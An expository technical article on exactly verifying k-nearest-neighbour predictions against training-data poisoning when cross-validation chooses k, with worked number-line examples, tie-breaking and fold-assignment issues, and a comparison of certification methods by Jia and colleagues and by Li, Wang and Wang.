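# Exact verification of k-nearest-neighbour predictions against data poisoning when cross-validation chooses k

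## Nearest-neighbour classification, the choice of k, and poisoned training data

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier finds the k labelled examples closest to an input and returns the most common label among them. It is one of the oldest methods in machine learning and is still widely used. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds a few bad examples to the labelled data, causing the classifier to return wrong labels. A user who suspects poisoning can ask whether a particular prediction would have been different without the bad examples, even if the user doesn't know which ones are bad.

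It is possible to determine exactly whether poisoned training data could change a kNN prediction, and since 2022 computer scientists have been working on ways to do so without trying every possible set of bad examples. The choice of k makes this hard. Users usually choose k by cross-validation on the same examples the attacker may have tampered with, so a bad example far from the input can still change the prediction by changing k.

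### Voting among neighbours

A training set T is a collection of points, each with a label. A point is a row of numbers, such as four measurements of a flower or the brightness of each pixel in an image. To classify a new input, kNN measures its distance to every point in T, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and predicts the most common label among the k nearest points. If k = 3 and the three nearest points are two stars and a triangle, the prediction is "star". Each neighbour has one vote, whatever its distance. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this voting and credits kNN to Fix and Hodges (1951) and Cover and Hart (1967).

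Nearest-neighbour classifiers need a rule for ties, because two training points can lie at the same distance and compete for the last place among the k, and two labels can receive the same number of votes. Implementations usually break distance ties at random. This is harmless in everyday use, but it complicates proving that a prediction stays the same, since the prediction might change even without an attacker. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the training points in a fixed order, for instance by a cryptographic hash of each point and its label, and by ranking the labels too.

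kNN takes little computation to set up because it builds no model in advance. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, list video recommendation, document categorisation and anomaly detection among its commercial and practical uses. They add that many such systems take their examples from online repositories or crowd-sourcing, where outsiders can contribute.

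### How cross-validation chooses k

With k = 1, a single mislabelled neighbour settles the prediction. With a very large k, distant points outvote the near ones. The usual way to find a value in between is p-fold cross-validation, which scores each candidate k by how well it predicts examples whose labels are already at hand:

1. Split T at random into p groups of roughly equal size.
2. Take one candidate k. For each group in turn, set the group aside, predict every point in it by a vote among its k nearest points in the other p − 1 groups, and record the fraction of wrong predictions.
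3. Average the p fractions. This average is the candidate's cross-validation error.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the k with the lowest error.

Suppose, for example, that T has eight points on a number line: stars at 1, 2 and 7, and triangles at 4, 20, 21, 23 and 26. The triangle at 4 is among stars, as a mislabelled point might be. The candidates for k are 1 and 3, and the points are split into four groups of two.

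| Group set aside | Wrong predictions at k = 1 | Wrong predictions at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | none | none |
| 2 and 21 | none | none |
| 4 and 23 | the point at 4 | the point at 4 |
| 7 and 26 | the point at 7 | none |
| Average error | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Both k = 1 and k = 3 misclassify the triangle at 4, because its three nearest points in the other groups are all stars. The choice of k depends on the star at 7. Its nearest neighbour in the other groups is the triangle at 4, so k = 1 misclassifies it, while at k = 3 the stars at 2 and 1 outvote that triangle. Cross-validation therefore chooses k = 3. The three nearest neighbours of an input at 5 are then the triangle at 4 and the stars at 7 and 2, so kNN predicts "star".

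In kNN, choosing k by cross-validation takes far longer than classifying a new input. Cross-validation makes a prediction for every point in T for each candidate k, and the candidates may range from 1 to 5,000. Li and colleagues estimate that finding the best k takes perhaps 30 minutes for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, while predicting one new input takes less than a minute once k is fixed.

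### Poisoned points and the removal view

Poisoning a small fraction of the training data can do serious damage, at least to models other than k-nearest neighbours. Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, cite an attack by Chen and colleagues on the face-recognition network VGG-Face that succeeded 97% of the time with less than 0.2% of the training data poisoned.

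Suppose an attacker has inserted at most n points into a clean training set, producing a set T. The defender has T but has never seen the clean set and doesn't know which points the attacker inserted. The defender can still consider every set obtained by deleting up to n points from T, and one of these must be the clean set. If the classifier gives a test input the same label with each of these sets as training data, it would have given that label with the clean set too.

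This way of putting the problem comes from Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, a paper that appeared at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2020. Its subject is decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, but the definition applies to any deterministic learning procedure. Drews and colleagues write the collection of possible clean sets as

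Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n },

where T \ T′ consists of the points that are in T and missing from T′. Those missing points are the removal set, the supposed poison. If L(T) stands for the classifier that procedure L produces from T, then the prediction for an input x is n-poisoning robust when

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δₙ(T).

For kNN, L has to include the choice of k, because cross-validation runs separately on each T′ and may select a different k for the vote that follows.

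The definition applies to one input at a time and does not use that input's true label. Li and colleagues count this as a significant advantage, because the true label is often unknown in practice. Because the definition ignores correctness, a prediction can be robust even when it is wrong. Jia and colleagues instead measure certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that the classifier is sure to get right under any attack of a given size. Computing it requires true labels.

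The threshold n is the user's assumption, based on what is known about where the data came from, and a robustness result guarantees nothing if the attacker inserted more than n points. A failure of robustness shows only that the current label and a different label are both compatible with at most n inserted points. It does not show that anybody attacked, because a clean training set will also have inputs near the border between two classes whose labels depend on one or two points.

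The removal view also fits only an attacker who adds training points. Jia and colleagues allow for an attacker who modifies and deletes points too, and removing points from T cannot restore a point that the attacker deleted.

### Three verdicts

A program that checks a prediction under this definition can return one of three verdicts. "Certified" means that it has proved the prediction n-poisoning robust. "Falsified" means that it has found a removal set, called a witness, for which the rerun classifier returns a different label. "Unknown" means that it has done neither. Li and colleagues intend users to keep certified predictions and discard falsified ones.

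A verification method is sound if its "certified" verdicts are always true, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction, given enough time. Both terms come from program verification. A method that never certifies anything is sound, so knowing that a method is sound is of little use without also knowing how often it reaches a verdict.

Fast methods tend to be sound but incomplete because they reason about ranges of outcomes instead of individual training sets. Drews and colleagues give an example from one branch of a decision tree, where seven training points are white, two are black, and an attacker may have inserted any two of the nine. Removing two white points leaves five out of seven, so the white share can't fall below 5/7. The simplest version of their calculation bounds the number of white points and the total separately, which gives a lower bound of 5/9. This bound is safe,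 but it allows for five white points out of nine, which cannot occur. If such over-approximation is large enough, the ranges for two labels overlap even though the true shares never cross, and the method has to leave a robust prediction undecided.

### Trying every removal set

An exact method follows directly from the definition, and Li and colleagues use it as their baseline. It runs cross-validation on T, takes the vote, and records the label. Then, for each removal set of at most n points, it deletes those points, reruns cross-validation on the rest, and takes the vote again. If the label differs, it stops and returns "falsified" with that removal set as evidence. If no removal set changes the label, it returns "certified". The baseline is sound and complete when it has no time limit, and it returns "unknown" only if it reaches one.

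In the eight-point example with n = 1 there are eight removal sets to try. For an input at 24, all eight reruns return "triangle", because four triangles lie between 20 and 26 and at least three remain after any removal. The baseline therefore certifies this input. For the input at 5, deleting the star at 7 changes the prediction. Cross-validation then gives k = 1 an error of 1/8 and k = 3 an error of 3/8, because the stars at 1 and 2 no longer have two other stars to vote for them. It therefore selects k = 1, and the prediction becomes "triangle" because the nearest point to 5 is the triangle at 4. The verdict is "falsified", with the point at 7 as the witness. If k had stayed at 3, the label would have stayed "star", since the three nearest points would be those at 4, 2 and 1.

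Eight reruns are nothing, but the number grows very quickly. For a training set of |T| points, the count of non-empty removal sets is

C(|T|, 1) + C(|T|, 2) + … + C(|T|, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Four training points give 4 removal sets for n = 1, 10 for n = 2 and 14 for n = 3. Drews and colleagues work out that a training set of 13 points, with up to two removed, already requires 92 decision trees (counting the one that uses all the points), and that 1,000 points with up to ten removed require about 10²³.

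Li and colleagues run their smallest experiment on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, with 135 training points. The number of removal sets is 135 for n = 1, 9,180 for n = 2 and 410,175 for n = 3, and each set needs a fresh cross-validation. One cross-validation is quick on a dataset this small, so the baseline can still finish at the lowest thresholds. On MNIST the baseline is impractical even at n = 1, which gives 60,000 removal sets. At 30 minutes each, the cross-validations alone would take almost three and a half years if run one after another. The chosen k does not depend on the input, so a user with many inputs could store it for each removal set and reuse it, but would still have to compute it 60,000 times. At n = 180, or 0.3% of the training set, the number of removal sets has more than 500 digits.

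Much of this work is unnecessary. Li and colleagues observe that the points around an input often belong almost entirely to one class, so no small removal could change the vote at any reasonable k, yet the baseline still checks every removal set before it certifies the prediction. When a removal set does change the prediction, it is usually one among a great many that do not, and the baseline has no way to choose which to try first. It also repeats nearly the same cross-validation for each removal set, although training sets that differ by a handful of points give almost identical cross-validation predictions.

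Early work on doing better analysed only the vote. Jia and colleagues (AAAI 2022) observe that each poisoned point can corrupt at most one of the k votes, and use the winning margin to derive how many poisoned points a prediction can withstand. Their method takes k as given. This is sound if k was fixed without looking at T, but Li and colleagues call it unsound when cross-validation chooses k. The input at 5 shows why, since no single removal changes its label as long as k stays at 3. *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, FMCAD 2022) analyses both the choice of k and the vote. Li and colleagues describe their method as the first to soundly verify n-poisoning robustness for the entire algorithm. It can certify a prediction or leave it unknown. Their 2023 ISSTA paper added a search for witnesses, so the program can also falsify robustness.

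## Stating the question so that it has an exact answer

For kNN, the procedure L in the definition of n-poisoning robustness has two stages, the choice of k and the vote. Write κ(T) for the k that cross-validation chooses from T, and V(T, k, x) for the label that wins the vote among the k points of T nearest to x. The prediction is then V(T, κ(T), x). Removing points from T can change the prediction by changing the chosen k or by changing which points are the nearest neighbours of x for a given k.

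### Direct and indirect influence

Li and colleagues call the influence of poisoned points direct when they change which points vote but leave k unchanged. In their illustration, k is 3 and most of an input's three nearest clean points are stars, but inserting one triangle close to the input makes triangles the majority. The influence is indirect when poisoned points change the k that cross-validation chooses. In the example of this, the inserted point lies outside the input's three nearest neighbours, but it changes k from 3 to 5, and the label changes from star to triangle.

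Let T′ be T after some points are removed. The influence of the removal is direct if V(T′, κ(T), x) differs from V(T, κ(T), x), and indirect if V(T, κ(T′), x) differs from V(T, κ(T), x). The location of a removed point doesn't determine which kind of influence it has. In the eight-point example above, the star at 7 was one of the three voters for the input at 5, but removing it changed the label only by changing k.

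A program can look for direct influence by examining the points near x. Li and colleagues say in their FMCAD slides that indirect influence requires checking all the poisoning situations, because cross-validation classifies every point in T and removing any point may change some of those classifications.

### Eleven points on a line

An example training set has eleven points on a number line, with stars at 1, 100, 101, 103 and 106.5, and triangles at −4.5, −2, 3.5, 104.8, 200 and 201. The input is at 0 and the candidates for k are 1 and 3. Cross-validation is leave-one-out, so each point is its own group and kNN predicts it from all the others. Because the groups are the same size, comparing average errors is the same as comparing the number of wrong predictions.

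| Training set | Wrong at k = 1 | Wrong at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 points | stars at 1, 103 and 106.5; triangles at 3.5 and 104.8 | star at 1; triangle at 104.8 |
| Without the triangle at 104.8 | star at 1; triangle at 3.5 | star at 1; triangles at 200 and 201 |

With all 11 points, k = 1 gives five errors and k = 3 gives two, so cross-validation chooses k = 3. The three points nearest to the input are the star at 1 and the triangles at −2 and 3.5, so kNN predicts "triangle".

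The triangle at 104.8 sits among stars. At k = 1 it accounts for three of the five errors, because kNN misclassifies it and also the stars on either side of it. At k = 3 it is misclassified too, but it prevents two other errors. The triangles at 200 and 201 each need two triangles among their three nearest points to be classified correctly, and the triangle at 104.8 is the second one for both. Without it, k = 1 makes two errors and k = 3 makes three, so cross-validation chooses k = 1 and the input takes the label of its nearest neighbour, the star at 1.

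So at n = 1 the prediction is not robust, and the witness lies more than a hundred units from the input, where the next-nearest triangle is at 3.5. A check that held k at 3 would miss this. The four points nearest to the input are a star and three triangles, and after any single removal the three voters all come from those four, so at least two of them are triangles. A certificate for fixed k would therefore pass, provided it considers only removals. (The formula of Jia and colleagues also allows for altered points and never certifies a two-to-one vote.)

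There are 11 possible single removals, and the table gives the outcome of a full rerun for each.

| Point removed | Errors at k = 1 | Errors at k = 3 | Chosen k | Label of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | triangle |
| Star at 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | triangle |
| Star at 100 or at 101 | 5 | 2 | 3 | triangle |
| Star at 103 or at 106.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | triangle |
| Triangle at −4.5 or at −2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | triangle |
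| Triangle at 200 or at 201 | 6 | 3 | 3 | triangle |
| Triangle at 104.8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | star |
| Triangle at 3.5 | 4 | 4 | tie | depends on the tie rule |

Nine removals leave the label unchanged and one flips it. Removing the triangle at 3.5 has no definite outcome yet, because the rule is to keep the k with the lowest error and more than one k has that error.

### Ties

A program that tries the candidates in increasing order chooses k = 1 if it switches only on a strictly lower error, and k = 3 if it also switches on an equal error. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues takes the k that minimises the error and doesn't specify how to break ties. The same is true of the pseudocode in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023), a companion paper on mislabelled training data.

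For the input at 0, the tie-breaking rule affects only the list of witnesses, since the triangle at 104.8 is a witness either way. For an input at 104.7, it decides the verdict. With all 11 points and k = 3, the voters are the triangle at 104.8 and the stars at 103 and 106.5, so the label is "star". The nine removals that keep k at 3 leave two stars among the three voters. Removing the triangle at 104.8 changes k to 1, but the nearest remaining point is the star at 103, so the label is still "star". Removing the triangle at 3.5 creates a tie in the choice of k. If ties go to the larger k, the label is still "star" and the prediction is 1-poisoning robust. If they go to the smaller k, the triangle at 104.8 decides the label because it is the nearest point, and the prediction is not robust. Both verdicts are exact, but they apply to two classifiers that differ only in their tie-breaking rule.

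The same tie produces a case where neither kind of influence changes the label alone. Suppose ties go to the smaller k, and consider an input at 3, which the full set of 11 points labels "triangle". If the triangle at 3.5 is removed but k stays at 3, the label is still "triangle". If every point is kept but k is set to 1, the label is also "triangle", because the point at 3.5 is the nearest. A real rerun without that point also changes k to 1, so the nearest point is the star at 1 and the label becomes "star". It therefore isn't enough for a verifier to test direct influence at the original k and then test the other values of k on the original points.

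Votes can also tie. This can't happen with two labels and an odd k, but Li and colleagues try every whole number from 1 to a tenth of |T| as a candidate k, and most of their datasets have ten or more classes. In one of their worked examples k is 2, the input's label is "star", and removing one star leaves one star against one triangle. They count this as a change of label, which is correct if the classifier would favour the triangle and cautious if it would favour the star. If a verifier resolves a tie in favour of the original label but the classifier resolves it the other way, the verifier could certify a prediction that isn't robust.

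An input at −0.5 is 1.5 away from both the star at 1 and the triangle at −2, so at k = 1 its label depends on which of them ranks first. (The points at 3.5 and −4.5 also tie for third place, but this is harmless because both are triangles.) Jia and colleagues break such ties with a fixed ranking, which matters here because the order of any two clean points then doesn't depend on the poisoned ones. Ranking points by a hash of their own contents has this property, but drawing a new random order for each training set doesn't, because removing some points could reorder the remaining ones.

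Someone who wants to keep random tie-breaking can strengthen the definition by requiring the same label for every way of breaking ties. Drews and colleagues do this for decision trees, where several yes-or-no tests can score equally well, and their algorithm carries all the tied choices forward. Under this definition, some kNN predictions fail even with no points removed, because the label already varies from run to run on T.

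### The assignment of points to groups

Leave-one-out cross-validation allows only one way of forming groups. Ordinary p-fold cross-validation splits T at random, and the split alone can change a prediction, even when no points are removed. In the eight-point example, with stars at 1, 2 and 7 and triangles at 4, 20, 21, 23 and 26, the original split led to k = 3 and the label "star" for the input at 5. Suppose the split had instead paired 1 with 7, 2 with 20, 4 with 21 and 23 with 26. At k = 1, the points at 4 and 7 are again misclassified. At k = 3, the star at 1 is misclassified too, because the star at 7 is now in the same group and can't vote for it. The errors are 1/4 and 3/8, so cross-validation chooses k = 1 and the input at 5 is labelled "triangle".

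If every rerun reshuffles the data, the verifier can't separate the effect of a removal from the effect of the shuffle. Li and colleagues avoid this in their search procedure by splitting T once and deleting each removal set from the existing groups. The other points stay in place, which also lets the program reuse most of the earlier computation. Their pseudocode for the exhaustive baseline instead calls the ordinary learning routine on each T′, and that routine makes its own split. The two procedures answer the same question only if the implementation makes the baseline use the original groups too.

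The inherited groups are a convention, so checking a witness by hand can give a different result. If someone deletes the witness from the file and runs standard software on the rest, the software will usually reshuffle the data, and it may choose a different k and may return the old label. A "certified" verdict also applies to only one split of T. It covers every removal set, but not the splits that a clean run might have drawn.

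One way to close the gap is to compute each point's group from the point itself, for example by hashing it and taking the remainder after division by p. A fresh run on T′ then reproduces the inherited groups exactly, though their sizes are only roughly equal. Leave-one-out also closes the gap. For most learning methods it takes a lot of computation because it trains one model per data point, but kNN trains no model, so it only has to search about a ninth more points for each prediction than with ten groups.

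Deleting points from existing groups leaves them slightly unequal in size, so an error in a smaller group counts for a little more in the average. Removing enough points could empty a group and leave its error rate undefined. In leave-one-out, the first removal empties a group, and the counts above omit that group. With ten groups and n at most about 2% of the training set, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, no group can become empty.

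### The candidate list

A verdict also depends on the list of candidate values of k. In the eleven-point example, the input at 0 would be robust at n = 1 if k = 3 were the only candidate, but adding k = 1 makes it non-robust. A longer list doesn't always make robustness harder to achieve, because an added candidate might have the lowest error after every removal, and cross-validation would then always choose it.

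The list of candidate k values can itself depend on the poisoned data. If the largest candidate is a tenth of |T|, the limit changes as points are removed. For Digits, a set of handwritten numeral images with 1,617 training points, the limit is 161, but it falls to 160 after the removal of 16 points. The search procedure of Li and colleagues updates the error sets that it stored for T, so it keeps the list made for T. A user who recomputed the limit for each clean set would have a slightly different classifier. In their paper on mislabelled data, Li and colleagues mention a much wider range, up to |T|(p − 1)/p, the number of points left when one of the p groups is set aside. For Digits with ten groups, this limit is 1,455, and it also shrinks when points are removed. Fixing a numerical list in advance removes this dependence on the data.

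### Preprocessing fitted on the same data

Practitioners often rescale each feature before running kNN, so that a feature measured in thousands doesn't outweigh one measured in fractions. A common method subtracts the feature's minimum and divides by its range. Both come from the training set, so a poisoned point can change the range.

Suppose two features both run from 0 to 10 in the clean data, the input is at (0, 0), and its nearest points are a star at (3, 0) and a triangle at (0, 4). After each feature is scaled to [0, 1], they lie at distances 0.3 and 0.4, so with k = 1 the label is "star". An attacker inserts a point at (10, 100). The second feature then runs from 0 to 100, the triangle's scaled distance falls to 0.04, and the label becomes "triangle". The inserted point doesn't vote and k is still 1, but the new scaling changes which clean point is nearest.

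Any verifier that starts from data already scaled with the poisoned range misses this attack. It would remove the point at (10, 100), leave the triangle at 0.04, and find nothing wrong. The definition can cover the case, since L may include the scaling step. But the methods of Li and colleagues list an input's neighbours in order of distance and assume that the order stays the same when some entries are removed. Rescaling after each removal breaks that assumption. The simple remedy is to fix the scale from outside knowledge, such as the 0 to 255 range of a pixel, or from a separate trusted sample.

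The same goes for feature extractors, which are programs that turn an image into a shorter row of numbers. Li and colleagues represent each MNIST digit by 36 numbers instead of its 784 pixels. Applying a fixed formula to each image separately is harmless, but an extractor learned from the training images can be changed by poisoned ones. Jia and colleagues use CLIP, an extractor already trained on other data, and report that it improves the certified accuracy of kNN by 43.0% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, when 500 training examples may be poisoned. Poison in the CIFAR10 training set can't change CLIP, but the guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's own training data.

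### Choosing n

A user can sometimes work out n from the rules for collecting the data. If a website accepts at most ten examples per account, and its owner expects at most three malicious accounts, then n = 30.

Drews and colleagues define robustness relative to any collection of possible clean sets, so a user who knows more about the data can ask a narrower question. If the user measured the point at 104.8, no removal set should contain it. The verdict on the input at 0 would then depend on the tie at 3.5.

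The definition has to say "at most" because, with kNN, one removal can undo the effect of another, so the intermediate cases can't be skipped. To illustrate their definition, Drews and colleagues describe ten suspected points and a collection made up of T and every subset with exactly ten points fewer. This covers an attacker who contributed ten points or none, but not one who contributed four. In the eleven-point example, removing the triangle at 104.8 changes the prediction for the input at 0 from triangle to star. If the triangle at 200 is removed as well, k = 1 makes three errors and k = 3 makes two, so cross-validation returns to k = 3 and the prediction is triangle again.

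Because Δₙ(T) includes every smaller removal set, a prediction that is robust for one n is robust for every smaller n, and a witness for one n is also a witness for every larger n. Each input therefore has a single threshold, the largest n at which its prediction is robust. A user who can't justify a particular n can look for this threshold and judge whether a larger attack is plausible.

Researchers usually report n as a percentage of T. The thresholds in the experiments of Li and colleagues run from 150 points out of 50,000 (0.3%) to 3 out of 135 (about 2%). These are benchmark settings, not estimates of what attackers do. The same percentage can also be a very different share of one class's examples, depending on the dataset. On Letter, which has 18,999 examples of the 26 letters, 1% is 190 points, or about a quarter of the examples of any one letter if the letters are about equally common.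 On Digits, 1% is 16 points, or about a tenth of one numeral's examples.

### Robust, but not necessarily right

The input at 104.7 shows that a robust prediction can be wrong. If ties go to the larger k, the predicted label "star" is 1-poisoning robust. The nearest training point, a tenth of a unit away, is a triangle, and the input may well be one too. The classifier would then be wrong with all 11 points and after the removal of any one of them. kNN reliably makes this kind of error where a small patch of one class sits inside a larger region of another.

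Adding up the verdicts for many inputs can also mislead. Jia and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which an attacker with three poisoned points can make the classifier get either input wrong, but not both. So even if a fifth of a user's predictions are non-robust, one attack may not be able to overturn all of the non-robust ones. Jia and colleagues work out joint guarantees for a relative of kNN in which every training point within a fixed distance votes, but find this hard to do for kNN because the neighbours of different inputs interact. Indirect influence makes the interaction stronger, because a poisoned point that moves k from 3 to 1 changes the voters for every input at once, whereas one that acts directly can affect only inputs in its own neighbourhood.

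## Checking the vote at every candidate k

Cross-validation takes up almost all the time of a rerun. A verifier can certify a prediction without it when the vote around the input is so one-sided that no removal of n points changes the label at any candidate k. The method uses a test for one fixed k, which is exact for removals.

### The k + n nearest points

Hold k fixed and rank the points of T by their distance from the input x, with a fixed rule for equal distances. Let N be the first k + n points in this ranking. A removal set of at most n points leaves at least k points of N in place. Every point outside N ranks behind them, and a removal doesn't reorder the points that stay, so the k nearest remaining points all belong to N. Whatever the removal set, a point that ranks below k + n never votes at this k. (T must have at least k + n points, which it easily does when the candidates stop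 at a tenth of |T| and n is a few per cent.)

The slides of Li and colleagues build up to this one removal at a time. With one neighbour removed, the voters are the k + 1 nearest points minus that one. With two removed, they are the k + 2 nearest minus those two, and so on. At the limit of n removals, the voters are always N, the k + n nearest points, minus exactly n points. If the removal set contains fewer than n points of N, the other points in N that don't vote are the lowest-ranked ones left after the removal.

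### An exact test for one k

Let y be the default label at this k, meaning the label that wins the vote among the k nearest points of T. The removal that does y the most harm takes away n points with label y. To test whether this changes the result, count the labels in N, subtract n from the count for y, and see whether y still wins. If c(l) is the number of points in N with label l, then y passes when

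c(y) − n > c(l) for every other label l.

The label y must lead every other label l by more than n among the k + n nearest points. A lead of exactly n is enough if the classifier's tie rule favours y over l.

If the check passes, no removal can change the label at this k. The voters are all but n of the points in N, so y keeps at least c(y) − n votes. Any other label l gets at most c(l) votes, its count in the whole of N. Since c(y) − n beats c(l), y wins.

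A fail proves that some removal does change the label. Suppose first that N has at least n points with label y, and remove any n of them. Exactly k points of N remain, so these are the voters. Label y has c(y) − n votes, every other label still has all its points, and at least one of them beats y. If N has fewer than n points with label y, remove them all. More than k points of N remain and none has label y, so y gets no votes and loses. (The subtraction gives a negative count for y here, which a program can treat as zero.)

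The test is therefore sound and complete for fixed k, provided it breaks tied votes as the classifier does. It can do this when the classifier breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the labels. Some classifiers instead give a tied vote to the label of the closest voter, which can't be determined from the vote counts. A verifier for such a classifier can treat every tie as a possible change in the prediction, which keeps the test sound but leaves some robust predictions unverified.

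Suppose k = 5 and the labels of the ten nearest points, in order, are star, star, star, star, triangle, star, star, triangle, star, triangle. The default label is star, by four votes to one.

| n | Labels among the 5 + n nearest points | Lead of "star" | Is the lead more than n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 stars, 1 triangle | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 6 stars, 1 triangle | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 6 stars, 2 triangles | 4 | yes |
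| 4 | 7 stars, 2 triangles | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 7 stars, 3 triangles | 4 | no |

At k = 5, "star" has only four votes, but removing any four points does not change the label because the next-nearest points that replace them include more stars. Removing five points can change it, by leaving two stars and three triangles.

### The vote-gap certificate

Jia and colleagues certify a vote at fixed k from the k current voters alone. They number the labels and give a tied vote to the label with the larger number. Let a be the winning label with s_a votes and b the runner-up with s_b votes. Their theorem guarantees that the label stays a as long as the number of poisoned points is at most

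⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and I(a > b) is 1 if a has the larger number and 0 otherwise. With six votes against two, the certificate covers two poisoned points if a wins ties and one if it doesn't.

The certificate covers modified and deleted points as well as inserted ones. The size of an attack that turns a training set D into D* is max(|D|, |D*|) − |D ∩ D*|, so a modified point counts once, not as a deletion plus an insertion. The theorem covers poisoned versions of a clean set, but the attack size is the same in both directions, so a defender who holds only the poisoned set T can apply the formula to T and conclude that the clean set gives the same label.

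Jia and colleagues prove the formula by noting that an attack of size e changes at most e of the k voters. Each change can take one vote from a and give one to b, so the gap falls by at most 2e. The formula gives the largest e for which the gap can't close.

The formula is loose when the attacker can only remove points. When a voter with label a is removed, the next training point in the ranking replaces it. If that point also has label a, the gap doesn't change, but the formula still deducts two votes because it must also cover attackers who can relabel points. For the ten points in the table, the gap at k = 5 is three, and the formula certifies n = 1 while the removal test certifies n = 4. The removal test certifies every vote that the formula does, because the formula covers removals and the removal test certifies every vote that is robust to them.

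The difference is largest at small k. The gap can't exceed k, so the formula never certifies more than k/2 poisoned points, and it certifies none at k = 1. Certifying n = 180 requires k to be at least 360. The removal test has no such ceiling, and at k = 1 it certifies n = 180 if the 181 nearest points all have the same label. The ceiling matters less in Jia and colleagues' experiments, where k is 5,000 by default.

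Their joint certificate, for the fixed-distance relative of kNN called radius nearest neighbours, takes a group of inputs whose predicted labels all differ. Deleting a star can cost votes only to the input predicted "star", so an attacker has to divide the deletions among the inputs. Inserted points may lie within range of every input, so the proof allows e new votes for the runner-up at each one. To change the prediction for input i, the attacker then needs at least

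s_a − s_b − e + I(a > b)

deletions there (or none, if this is negative), with the votes counted at input i. If these requirements add up to more than e, the attacker can't change every prediction in the group.

Suppose one input is predicted "star" and another "triangle", each by a gap of five votes over "circle", which wins ties. An attacker can change either prediction by adding three circles and deleting two points. Each deletion pairs with an addition to make one replacement, so the attack uses only three poisoned points. Changing both predictions would take four deletions, more than three poisoned points allow. The individual certificate covers only two poisoned points for each input, so at e = 3 it guarantees neither prediction. The joint certificate guarantees that at least one of them stays the same.

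The argument fails for kNN because the number of voters is fixed. A point inserted close to the input pushes out the k-th voter, so the predicted label can lose a vote without any deletion, and the deletions no longer add up as the proof requires.

The individual certificate for kNN assumes a fixed k, so it can be wrong when cross-validation chooses k. Suppose the three points nearest an input are triangles, the next four are stars, and cross-validation chooses k = 3 from the candidates 3 and 7. "Triangle" wins by three votes to none, so the formula certifies the prediction for n = 1. If removing one distant point changes the choice to k = 7, the label becomes "star" by four votes to three.

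### Running the test at every candidate

The quick check of Li and colleagues, which their 2023 paper calls QuickCertify, avoids this error without running cross-validation. Cross-validation has to return one of the candidates, so the check covers all of them. Its inputs are T, n and x, and it works as follows:

1. Line 1 creates an empty set of labels, LabelSet.
2. Line 2 starts a loop over the candidate values of k.
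3. Line 3 finds the winning label y among the k nearest points of T and adds it to LabelSet.
4. Lines 4 and 5 count the labels of the k + n nearest points, subtract n from the count for y, and return False if y no longer wins. This is the exact test for fixed k.
5. Lines 7 and 8 return False if LabelSet now has more than one label.
6. Line 11 returns True if the loop finishes without a failure.

True means that the prediction is n-poisoning robust. False means only that the verifier has to continue with more expensive methods.

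Li and colleagues leave out the full proof of soundness for lack of space, but the fixed-k result supplies most of it. Suppose the check returns True, and take any possible clean set T′ in Δₙ(T). Cross-validation on T′ chooses some candidate, κ(T′). The test in line 4 passed at that candidate, so

V(T′, κ(T′), x) = V(T, κ(T′), x).

LabelSet has only one label, so every candidate gives the same label on T, including the one that cross-validation chose from T:

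V(T, κ(T′), x) = V(T, κ(T), x).

Together, the two equations state that the prediction from T′ equals the prediction from T.

The proof uses only one fact about cross-validation, which is that it returns a candidate. A certificate from the quick check therefore holds for every way of splitting T into groups and every rule for ties between candidates, even if the user reshuffles the data before each run. It also holds if the list of candidates shrinks as points are removed, because the check has already covered every remaining value. The check still needs a fixed ranking of the training points and preprocessing that doesn't depend on T.

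Line 3 takes y from the k nearest points, which matches the explanation in the paper's text. This is correct because y is defined as the label that the classifier would return at that k. Taking y from the k + n nearest points instead would give the same verdicts. If a label leads by more than n among the k + n nearest points, it wins among any k of them, including the k nearest. Both versions therefore find the same label whenever the check in line 4 passes, and both return False otherwise.

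Including k = 1 among the candidates makes the check strict. At k = 1, any of the n + 1 nearest points could cast the only vote after n removals, so they must all have the same label. On MNIST, Li and colleagues use the whole numbers from 1 to 6,000 as candidates. At n = 180, the check therefore certifies an input only if its 181 nearest training images all show the same digit and, for k = 6,000, that digit leads by more than 180 votes among the nearest 6,180 images.

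With candidates this close together, line 7 never affects the result. Moving from k to k + 1 adds one point to the neighbourhood, which shrinks a label's lead by at most one. So if a label leads by more than n at one candidate, no other label can lead by more than n at the next. The winner can change without line 4 detecting it only if two consecutive candidates are at least 2n + 1 apart, as in a short list such as 1, 10 and 100 with a small n.

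### Two small examples

Li and colleagues illustrate the check with two drawings, both with n = 2 and the candidates 1 and 3. In one, the five points nearest the input are all stars. At k = 1, removing two of the three nearest points leaves one star. At k = 3, removing two of the five nearest leaves three stars. The label stays "star" at both candidates after the removals, so the check returns True.

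In the other drawing, the nearest point is a star and the next two are triangles. At k = 1 the label is "star", but only one of the three nearest points is a star, so subtracting two stars leaves only triangles. The label changes, and the check returns False at line 5 without reaching k = 3. That candidate would also have failed, because its label on the full set is "triangle", which gives LabelSet a second member, and because removing two triangles from the five nearest points changes the label to "star".

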